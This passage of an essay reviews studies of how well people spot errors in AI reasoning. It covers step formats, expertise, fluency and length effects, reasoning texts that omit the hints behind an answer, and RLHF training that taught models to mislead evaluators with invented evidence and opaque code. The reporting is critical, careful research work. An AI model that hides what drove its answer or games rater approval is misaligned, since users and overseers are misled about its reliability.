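| Majority of several chains | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Direct answer | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Plan, then solution | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Template | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 | 7 |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is large even for such small groups. If we include the flawed chains that participants judged sound or could not decide about, they located 21 of 24 errors in plain chains and 12 of 27 in templates.

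Participants seem to have had a fair idea of which formats helped them find errors. When asked which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, they most often chose the smaller questions (13 votes) and the plain chain (10), the two formats in which they had done best. Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred formats that did not help them most. The planned format was the overall favourite, and participants who used it named the wrong step almost as often as the right one, but it beat the plain chain by only two votes. Participants seem to have wanted other things from their favourite format besides help finding errors. Lim and colleagues also point out that the smaller questions produced the most false alarms, but they differed from the plain chain by only three responses.

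Participants who found the right step often could not say what was wrong with it. They picked the right kind of error from a short list in only 43 of 109 cases.

The two studies varied different things, which may explain why structured displays beat plain text in one and a plain chain beat more structured formats in the other. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed its layout, while Lim and colleagues changed the instructions to the model, so the texts also differed in length, wording and content. A graph shows which earlier numbers a step uses, and a reader needs to know that to check the step. A plan or a template gives the reader more text and more places where the error might be. The plain chains in the second study were also divided into steps, unlike the paragraphs in the first. Marking the steps and the links between them probably helps readers, and adding material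 around them may not, though neither study tested this directly.

### Problems the reader cannot solve

The high-school graduates in the study by Palod and colleagues were given problems from JEE Advanced, the entrance examination for India's leading engineering institutes. One problem asks for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) between −π/2 and π/2. Replacing x with −x turns 1/(1 + eˣ) into eˣ/(1 + eˣ), and the two fractions add up to 1, so the integral is half that of x² cos x, or π²/4 − 2. Someone who remembers school calculus can follow this explanation and still be unsure whether the substitution is allowed.

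The researchers recruited participants online and put 25 in each of five groups. One group saw only the answer from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Each of the other four groups also saw one addition, which was either the model's raw reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against the answer. The wrong answers were the model's own mistakes rather than errors the researchers had inserted. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

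The table shows how often each group accepted right and wrong answers. The gap between the two rates measures how well the group told them apart. It would be 0 for someone guessing and 100 for a perfect judge. The paper's tables differ from one another by about a point, so the last column doesn't exactly match what the other columns would give.

| What the reader saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Correct verdicts |
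|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.8% |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.4% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

Even the best groups were wrong about four times in ten, when a coin would have been wrong five times in ten.

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that reasoning and summaries of it "can hinder the detection of incorrect AI answers". Participants accepted 54.2% of wrong answers when they saw the answer alone and 54.0% when they also saw the reasoning. With a summary, they accepted slightly fewer. Only the one-sided argument raised the rate, by about four points. Seeing the raw reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points.

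In the paper's table, false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest in the group that saw the answer alone, at 47.3%, and fell to 41.9% with the raw reasoning. Yet the paper also states that reasoning increased false trust. Palod and colleagues attribute the answer-only group's high figure to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but they assigned people to groups at random, so the other groups should have known just as little.

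Their practical warning still holds. In this study, people accepted just as many wrong answers with the reasoning as without it. Reading it only helped them reject fewer right answers, which isn't the help they need when a wrong answer could do serious harm.

The samples are also small, with about 100 judgments behind each acceptance rate, and the paper reports no significance tests. With samples this size, two groups that behaved identically could easily differ by 7 points. The rise in acceptance of right answers is about twice that and may well be real, but most of the other differences in the table could be due to chance.

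After each verdict, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Among those who saw the raw reasoning, 56.5% of responses were yes. The published percentages imply that in these cases participants accepted 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, so they hardly distinguished between them. In the other cases, they accepted 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. Perhaps the reasoning behind wrong answers was more often confusing, and readers rightly took their confusion as a warning. But some people may have called the reasoning unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

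### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod and colleagues recommend showing users arguments on both sides. With these arguments, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than they did with the answer alone. The summary had smaller effects in the same directions, although Palod and colleagues describe the two-sided arguments as the only condition with both effects.

Compared with the raw reasoning, the two-sided explanation made people more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong answers was almost the same, at 20.8 and 21.0 points, but they accepted fewer of both. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers are wrong. A reader given arguments for and against would accept about 23 of the wrong answers and reject 16 of the right ones. With the raw reasoning, she would accept 27 and reject 12 or 13, so she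 would make about 40 mistakes either way. The two-sided version is preferable if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it often does in medicine or engineering. However, the drop in wrong answers accepted is small enough to be due to chance, so the idea is promising but needs a larger trial.

The arguments against an answer may also be weaker than they sound. The AI's answer to the integral above was right, but a second model was required to generate an argument that it might be wrong. The argument was only that someone could misapply the symmetry, or get a sign wrong in one part and arrive at π²/4 + 2, another of the options. A reader who can do the calculation will see that neither mistake occurred. Otherwise, he learns only that mistakes are possible, as they are in any calculation. This may make him less ready to accept answers in general, but it doesn't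 give him a specific step to check.

### What the reader already knew

Before seeing the AI's answer, each participant said whether they knew the answer immediately, might solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. Those who said they knew it then gave their own answer. The table shows the share of correct verdicts at each level of familiarity.

| What the reader saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
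|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Raw reasoning | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

When shown only the AI's answer, people who said they knew the solution judged 80% of answers correctly, while everyone else did slightly worse than guessing. Someone with her own answer can compare it with the AI's. Explanations helped the people without an answer, but their accuracy never rose above 64%. The summary, which is what the large AI companies offer their users, was little help to those who thought they might solve the problem with more time.

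Surprisingly, people who knew the answer did worse with the raw reasoning, or with arguments on both sides, than with no explanation. Perhaps the extra text made some of them doubt a correct judgment. But Palod and colleagues do not give the number of judgments in each cell, and some of these percentages could come from as few as 13 judgments. The left-hand column is therefore too uncertain to show that explanations harm people who know the subject. Participants also rated their own familiarity, and presumably claimed it more often for easier problems, so the table does not separate the effect of knowing more from the effect of having an easier question.

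### Whether a web search can replace expertise

Outside a laboratory, a reader who can't judge a step can look it up. The best-known test of how much this helps is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions and tried to make them "Google-proof", so that a search would not reveal the answer. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

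*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, despite spending over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the field scored 65%, or 74% after an adjustment for mistakes they later identified.

Guessing inflated the outsiders' score. A person who knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest would score k + (1 − k)/4 on average. The outsiders' score of 34% then corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers, and the specialists' score of 65% to knowing 53%. Half an hour of searching therefore closed very little of the gap between the two groups.

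GPQA shows that search is a poor substitute for expertise on hard scientific questions, but it doesn't measure how much search helps someone check a given chain of reasoning. It uses questions designed to be hard to answer by searching, and many real questions are easier to look up. One search would show that the tax exemption in the earlier example no longer exists. The outsiders also had to produce an answer, whereas someone checking an AI's reasoning can search for the names and formulas in its steps.

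It does show how hard it is to check an AI by working out the answer oneself. On GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of 198 questions, the leading model scores 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, which leaves about seven wrong answers. The subset includes a question only if both specialists who tried it answered correctly and most outsiders got it wrong, so the human scores for the full set do not apply to it. An outsider who answered all 198 questions would probably disagree with the model on well over a hundred, nearly always because she was wrong. With so many false alarms, she would struggle to pick out the model's seven or so real errors.

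Search can also fail because people do not use it. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025), researchers built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems with the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines. Every reply had a button below it for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus for using it.

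Learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a news release from the lead researcher's university. Learners who met errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% for those whose chatbot made none. Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, so 15% is a minimum for detection. But their much lower practice scores suggest that most errors went unnoticed.

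Introductory statistics is easy to look up, and the learners had a textbook, but part of the trouble was deciding when to consult it. Some learners checked the chatbot's reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This habit saves an expert a lot of time because she knows enough to notice most errors, but it leads a beginner to check almost nothing. Participants with less prior knowledge of statistics also had larger drops in their practice scores when the chatbot made errors, which fits this explanation.

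A reader who relies on search therefore has to suspect the right sentence and then understand what she finds. The statistics learners mostly failed to suspect the right sentence. The outsiders who took GPQA had a definite question and half an hour to investigate it, but they still mostly failed to understand what they found.

### Comparing readers on the same material

Participants detected 94% of errors in one study and rejected 46% of wrong answers in another, but the studies differ in too many other ways for the gap to measure the effect of knowledge.

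| Study | Readers | Share of items wrong | Origin of the errors | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | American undergraduates | 90% | Injected, nine kinds | Judge the solution and name the step |
| Lim and colleagues | People recruited in university classes | 43% | Injected, two kinds | Name the step |
| Palod and colleagues | High-school graduates recruited online | 50% | The model's own mistakes | Judge the answer |
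| Li and colleagues | Statistics learners | Not comparable | Programmed factual errors | Report problems while studying |

An error injected into a clear chain of four or five steps is probably easier to spot than one that a reasoning model made on a hard problem and carried through pages of text. People also look harder when their task is to find a faulty step than when they are trying to learn statistics. The high-school graduates might have done better with short solutions that had one false line each, and the undergraduates might have done worse with natural errors in long solutions to school problems. Some of the difference in results must come from these differences in material and task, but we cannot tell how much from these studies.

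Researchers can only isolate the effect of knowledge by giving the same material to readers who know the subject and readers who don't. The Loughborough experiment gave mathematical proofs to mathematicians and students, and the mathematicians did far better. But people rather than an AI had written the proofs, and the students were all studying mathematics at university, so they already knew some of the subject.

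Recent work with AI answers supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), novices and experts took a test with help from an AI assistant, and the experts were more likely to recognise and ignore its false statements. Experts mainly used the assistant to confirm what they already thought, while novices used it to learn what they did not know. The study gives no detection rate for either group. *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023) found that students could judge ChatGPT's answers adequately when they had the relevant prior knowledge. Without it, they had trouble recognising answers that contained nothing false but missed the main point of the question. Crowdworkers overlooked similar omissions in the moral scenarios.

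*Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (2026) describes how checking changes with knowledge. Twenty students tried a physics problem and then asked a chatbot to solve it. Those who had solved the problem fully or in part examined the physics and mathematics of the AI's solution. Twelve of the 20 had difficulty following the mathematics, although it did not go beyond their course. Because all the AI's solutions were correct, the study can't show how many errors students would have found, whether or not they had solved any of the problem themselves.

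People with some training in a subject can still miss errors. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students compared several models' answers to problems about digital logic circuits. On seven of the problems, none of the models matched the official solution, yet the students labelled a wrong answer as correct in 68% of their judgments. The researchers asked which model was right, and that question encourages people to pick one, so the figure may overstate how convinced the students were.

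Specialists also miss errors when correctness is a matter of judgment. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the altered ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. A rating has no steps to check, and experienced teachers can reasonably disagree about it, so these figures are better evidence of how well experts judge quality than of how well they check an argument.

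Researchers could settle the question by showing specialists and outsiders the same mix of sound and flawed AI solutions and asking both groups to name any faulty step. The science questions in *FindTheFlaws* would suit this experiment well because each already has a sound solution and a misleading one. Giving half the outsiders web access would also show how much searching helps them check the reasoning.

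## Why a wrong answer with visible steps is believed

The high-school graduates who judged entrance-exam problems accepted about half of the wrong answers, whether or not they saw the reasoning. Most of them could not confirm the steps, so they must have judged by something else, such as how the text read, how long it was or how well they felt they had followed it. Experiments have tested these influences one at a time, but mostly with single answers or short explanations instead of long chains of steps. They are therefore better evidence that an influence exists than of how strongly it affects someone reading visible steps.

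### Fluent wording

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily a person takes something in. People treat ease as a sign that a statement is true or that they have understood it. This often works with human authors, because someone who explains tax law clearly usually knows some tax law. It works badly with language models, which write equally smooth sentences whether the content is right or wrong.

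Researchers at Radboud University compared an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information with a curt one that made no mistakes. Users rated the two equally highly, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. The users had passed a quiz on the subject, so they knew something about it, but they may not have known every fact that the eloquent chatbot got wrong. They may have missed the errors, or they may have noticed some and forgiven them because the chatbot was otherwise pleasant to use.

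Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found a similar effect when they compared more and less conversational chatbots. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people tend to be wary of machines because they assume machines lack intuition and are poor at subjective decisions. A more conversational chatbot weakened that assumption, and users trusted it more even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Sundar points out that a chatbot's reply seems tailored to the user's question because it addresses that exact question. Step-by-step reasoning probably has the same appeal, because it works through the user's own numbers and circumstances, but the study did not test reasoning.

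Readers seem to rely more on surface features as the material gets harder. In a study by Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), evaluators did so as the tasks became denser, and they let well-formed errors pass. A non-expert relies on these features from the start because she can test so little of the content. A confident tone is another such feature, and it made crowdworkers report fewer errors in the moral scenarios. Training that rewards persuasive answers may produce more such features.

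### Longer explanations

A non-expert can see how long an explanation is without understanding it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people a model's explanations of its answers and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. Trusting length makes sense with human authors, because a person who writes two pages in support of a claim has usually spent time on it. But a model can write that much in support of almost any claim within seconds.

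In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a less regular pattern. They recruited 24 people, most of them professionals in fields such as finance, consulting and healthcare. Each person judged 15 GPT-5 outputs on questions adapted from the Watson-Glaser test of critical thinking, which some employers give to job applicants. Each output contained a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion, in 42 to 150 words. Eight were correct. In the other seven, the researchers kept the analysis but made the conclusion wrong.

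One question is whether a statement about free speech in modern democracies depends on the assumption that free speech was not always important to democracy. In the analysis, the statement is only about the present, so it does not need the assumption and the conclusion is "no". Changing that conclusion to "yes" would create the kind of error the researchers planted, and a reader could catch it by comparing the last line with the lines above it.

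Participants nevertheless missed most of these errors. By the researchers' statistical estimate, they caught a wrong conclusion 25% of the time in short outputs, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones, while random guessing would catch 50%. They accepted correct outputs 72%, 81% and 80% of the time for the same three lengths. With short outputs, they were slightly more likely to accept a wrong conclusion (75%) than a correct one (72%).

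Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be a "sweet spot", but the evidence is thin. Each question appeared at only one length, and the seven wrong outputs were divided among three length groups, so each group had only two or three on average. The medium group may have contained errors that were easier to find. Even the study's "medium" and "long" outputs were far shorter than raw reasoning text, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

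More strikingly, people accepted a conclusion when the correct reasoning against it was on the same screen. Many participants noticed a mismatch in some outputs, including one who wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". But Friedman and colleagues report, from an early look at the written comments, that participants tended to defer to the conclusion instead of scrutinising the reasoning. Such readers may treat the steps mainly as a sign that somebody has done the work. The crowdworkers who looked for errors in the moral scenarios caught contradictions more often (69%), perhaps because the researchers had asked them about the reasoning. Friedman and colleagues asked whether the response was correct, which is closer to what a user wants to know.

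### Overestimating one's own performance

Readers can also misjudge how well they are doing. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people in the United States were given ten logic problems like those in the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and had to consult an AI assistant at least once per problem before answering. One group saw only the assistant's answer, another saw its full reasoning and could then press a button to reveal the answer, and the third saw a summary of the reasoning with the answer. Afterwards, participants estimated how many problems they had solved correctly.

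| What participants saw | Problems solved | Own estimate | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Full reasoning | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |

The researchers chose the problems so that the assistant got five of the ten right. Someone who copied its answer every time would have scored five. All three groups scored higher, but those who read the full reasoning came closest to five.

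People in every group thought they had solved about eight problems, even though their scores differed. The group that scored worst overestimated by 2.44 problems, compared with 1.74 for the group that saw only answers, so most of the overestimation occurred without any visible steps. Seeing the reasoning did not raise people's estimates of their own performance, but they also did not notice that they were doing worse.

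People also had little idea whether they had done better or worse than others. Within each group, the correlation between people's estimates and their scores was 0.10 or lower, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two always rise together. People estimated this poorly even though they were offered 40 pence if their estimate matched their score.

Participants also rated their confidence after every problem, and Fernandes and colleagues scored these ratings with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the confidence, as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. An answer given with 90% confidence has a squared difference of 0.81 if it is wrong and 0.01 if it is right. The three groups averaged 0.289 with the answer alone, 0.296 with the summary and 0.342 with the full reasoning. All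 three averages are worse than 0.25, the score for answering "50%" every time.

The study does not establish that length alone caused the drop in performance with full reasoning. GPT-5's raw reasoning is not public, so the full-reasoning group used a smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, while the other two groups used GPT-5. The two models scored the same on the ten problems, but their writing could differ in clarity. Only the full-reasoning group had to press a button to see the answer, and some may not have done so.

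The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is better controlled because both groups used GPT-5. The summary raised trust and made the assistant more appealing to use, but it did not change scores.

Fernandes and colleagues also found that the displays were linked to overestimation through how pleasant and interesting people considered the assistant, rather than how much they trusted it. They suggest that people mistake an easy, enjoyable experience for good performance. But the causation could be reversed, because people who believe they have done well may describe the assistant more favourably.

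Fernandes and colleagues measured how well people thought they had scored, which is not quite the same as how well they felt they understood. They cite earlier research in which reading fluent explanations made people feel they understood more without improving their comprehension. They also cite work on "placebic" explanations, which look like justifications but contain no useful information, and which still influenced trust. The entrance-exam study is consistent with this research, since participants who said the raw reasoning had helped them understand accepted most of the wrong answers. These studies suggest that non-experts often lack a reliable sense of their own understanding, which they need in order to know when to ask someone else.

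### Giving up "I don't know"

When a non-expert cannot confirm a step, the most accurate thing he can say is often that he can't tell. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that people rarely said this once an AI had offered them an answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were each asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

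The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong. Its advice did not involve chains of reasoning. In the first experiment, participants could ask the live model each question. Because the model sometimes failed to respond, the second experiment used wrong answers generated in advance. In the fifth, participants saw the advice without asking for it.

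| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 36% | 6% |
| Second | No | 44% | 3% |
| Third | No | 17% | 1% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| Fifth, advice shown unasked | No | 35% | 1% |
| Fifth, advice shown unasked | Yes | 39% | 7% |

The third experiment also measured confidence. Without money at stake, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 when AI advice was available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The fall in accuracy resulted from the experiment's design, so it isn't evidence about AI systems in general. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the questions correctly. The more informative result is that people who would otherwise have said they didn't know became willing to answer, and felt confident in their answers.

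Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know that. Someone who has found AI answers mostly right in the past can reasonably accept another, particularly when a wrong answer carries no penalty, as in the first two experiments.

The conditions with money at stake weaken this defence. Participants in those conditions gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering paid off only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the third experiment, the stakes made people somewhat more careful. They asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and answered 17% of the questions correctly instead of 10%. But they still declined only 2%. On those figures, the average participant with AI advice lost nearly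 40 cents over six questions, when declining them all would have lost nothing.

When the money affected how often people said "I don't know", the effect was small and about the same with and without AI advice. In the fourth experiment, where a reminder of the stakes came before every question, the share of "I don't know" answers rose by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 with it. The researchers had expected the money to make people more willing to say "I don't know", and AI advice to weaken that effect.

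Someone reading a worked solution also sees a ready-made answer, and the steps give him further reasons to accept it. He is probably no more willing than the film participants to say that he doesn't know, but the experiments did not test this. Some studies of step-checking gave participants no way to say so. In the entrance-exam study, for example, a participant who had no idea still had to accept or reject the answer.

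### Whether the steps record how the model reached the answer

Readers may also believe an answer because they take the steps as a record of how the model reached it, and so assume that the sensible considerations they see there determined the answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which parts of a reasoning text influenced later parts.

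The researchers collected reasoning texts that two open-weight models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen-3, had written for 15 school-level word problems. To test what a sentence depended on, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept the rest, and had the model rewrite the later one. They set the model to always choose its most likely next token, so that only the deletion could cause a change. If the new sentence meant something different, they concluded that the original had depended on the deleted one. They then showed 80 people with university degrees a target sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four would change the target if removed.

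In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that led the model to write it is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When the researchers removed that sentence, the model began a different one, about what it should find first. A reader would naturally choose the sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but removing it had no such effect, presumably because the distance also appears in the question.

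Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Those with more education or more experience with AI did no better. When at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, it was correct only about 40% of the time.

The sprint problem also shows how narrow this test is. Removing a filler phrase changed the next sentence, but it may not have changed the final answer of 540 metres. The reader who chose the restatement wasn't wrong about the argument either, because a person justifying "each sprint is 60 metres" would point to the problem. Levy and colleagues show that people can't tell from the text what led the model to write each sentence, but the model's argument could still be sound.

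In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's reasoning text leaves out influences on its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believed the answer was A. When a hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning text mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the remaining cases, the reader saw an argument for the answer with no sign that the hint had changed it. The texts that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omission.

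Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones. A hint planted by researchers is also a special case, although real questions contain plenty of hints, such as what the user suspects, what a friend told them or which answer they would prefer. A summary of the reasoning may also leave out an influence that the raw text mentioned.

### Proofs and recommendations

This gap matters less when the displayed steps are enough to establish the answer. A reader can judge a complete proof without knowing what happened inside the model. For example, a model might prove that the minimum of x + 1/x is 2.5 when x is at least 2. If the steps hold, the answer is right, even if the model took it from a hint and wrote the proof afterwards.

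A diagnosis, by contrast, can be wrong even when every stated reason for it is true. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has chest pain and thinks it is heartburn. The chatbot replies that the pain comes after meals, that it gets worse when he lies down, that these are typical signs of acid reflux, and that he should take an antacid. He can confirm the first two statements from his own experience and look up the third, but all three could also be true of a man with heart disease. The conclusion depends on how the model weighed reflux against other causes, which the reply does not show. His own suggestion of heartburn may have influenced the answer, as the professor's opinion did in the experiment, without appearing among the reasons. Checking the three statements therefore does not show him whether they are the actual reasons for the answer, or whether they are enough to support it.

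Human doctors also leave things out when they explain a diagnosis, and may not know everything that influenced them. But their patients can usually consider more than the explanation, including the doctor's training, licence and results with earlier patients.

A reader can tell the two cases apart by asking whether the answer could still be wrong if every displayed statement were true. The diagnosis easily could be, but the proof could not. This is harder than it looks for a non-expert, who may mistake an incomplete proof for a complete one, as with the argument that the minimum of x + 1/x was 2. Many answers also contain both kinds of reasoning. In a tax calculation, anyone can recompute the amount due from the income, the rate and the deductions. But whether the taxpayer qualifies for a deduction may be a matter of judgment, and the model may have decided it on grounds that the calculation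 doesn't show.

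## How training on human approval affects which errors remain

Fluent wording and a confident tone make readers less likely to notice errors, and developers have long trained language models on readers' judgments. This training tends to remove the errors that readers notice, but it doesn't directly remove the ones they miss and can make those more common.

### From ratings to a trained model

The usual way to train a model on human approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a model that can already write answers. People pick the better of two answers to the same question, or judge a single answer right or wrong. Asking people to rate every answer during training would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgments.

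The reward model gives each answer a score. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is commonly 1/(1 + e^(b−a)). This is 50% when the scores are equal and 88% when A leads by 2 points. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three things: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how the reward model scores it. Training directly optimizes only the score. If raters overlook a kind of error, the reward model learns not to penalize it.

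Suppose a chatbot calculates tax bills for self-employed people. Its raters have calculators but don't know tax law. Before training, 20 of every 100 answers contain an arithmetic slip, and another 20 subtract a deduction the government has abolished. The raters reject most of the answers with slips. They can't tell the answers with the abolished deduction from correct ones, so they approve 90% of both. Assume training corrects all the slips and changes nothing else.

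| Answer | Before training | Approved | After training | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 54 | 80 | 72 |
| Arithmetic slip | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Abolished deduction | 20 | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 76 | 100 | 90 |

More of the chatbot's answers are now correct, and false trust has fallen from 29% (22 of 76 approved answers were wrong) to 20% (18 of 90). But the raters now approve 90% of the wrong answers, compared with 55% before. This is because training has removed most of the errors they could catch, not because they have become worse at checking or the chatbot has learned to mislead them. A user with the same knowledge as the raters therefore gains almost nothing by checking.

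Training can also reward a mistake. Claiming the abolished deduction lowers the tax bill, which raters may like. If they approve 95% of the answers that include it and 85% of those that correctly leave it out, the reward model will tend to score answers with the mistake higher, and further training will make the mistake more common.

### An experiment with stories and programs

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with real people, using models that were small by 2024 standards. In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct. They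 could write and run their own tests.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The evaluators checked programs in a similar way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests for each.

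| Training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On those questions, training changed how the model argued for its wrong answer or wrote the code.

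Before training on human approval, a wrong argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. One included statistics that were not in the passage, and the evaluator took them as proof. Faulty programs often failed the first test an evaluator tried before training, but afterwards some passed every test the evaluators wrote and still failed most of the benchmark's tests. The programs were also harder to read after training, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests.

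The evaluators didn't put in less effort after training. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the programs after. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy rose and wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the ratings, rather than training in general, caused the problem. But the evaluators were experienced at these tasks and mainly lacked time, so the figures don't show how people without the relevant knowledge would have done.

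### What the model and its judge could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading experiment gave the model little chance of learning to answer correctly. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models scored each argument without the passage, using only the question and the two possible answers.

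Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with general preferences. They used a newer language model, had it reason in steps, and gave the full passage to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they again hid the passage from the reward model and cut it short for the language model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped program length, which may have encouraged dense programs.

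Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators often can't check a long source in the time they have. Their paper did not mention this, though, and presented the setup as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so they have not overturned the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models, but they have weakened the case that ordinary training produces such models. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in commercial systems optimised for users' feedback.

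The flaw makes the experiment more relevant to non-experts in one respect. A reward model that never sees the passage is in much the same position as a rater who doesn't know the tax law, because both can judge an argument only by how it sounds. The comparison is imperfect because the model in the experiment usually couldn't have found the right answer either, while a chatbot may have read the current law. But the chatbot would still get no extra reward for applying the law correctly if its raters liked the wrong answer just as much.

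### Rewarding each step

Raters can also judge the steps one by one. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach, called process supervision, with outcome supervision, which considers only the final answer. Outcome supervision is easy to automate in mathematics because a program can compare the answer with a known one. But it gives full credit to a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, and when the answer is wrong, it doesn't show where the mistake was.

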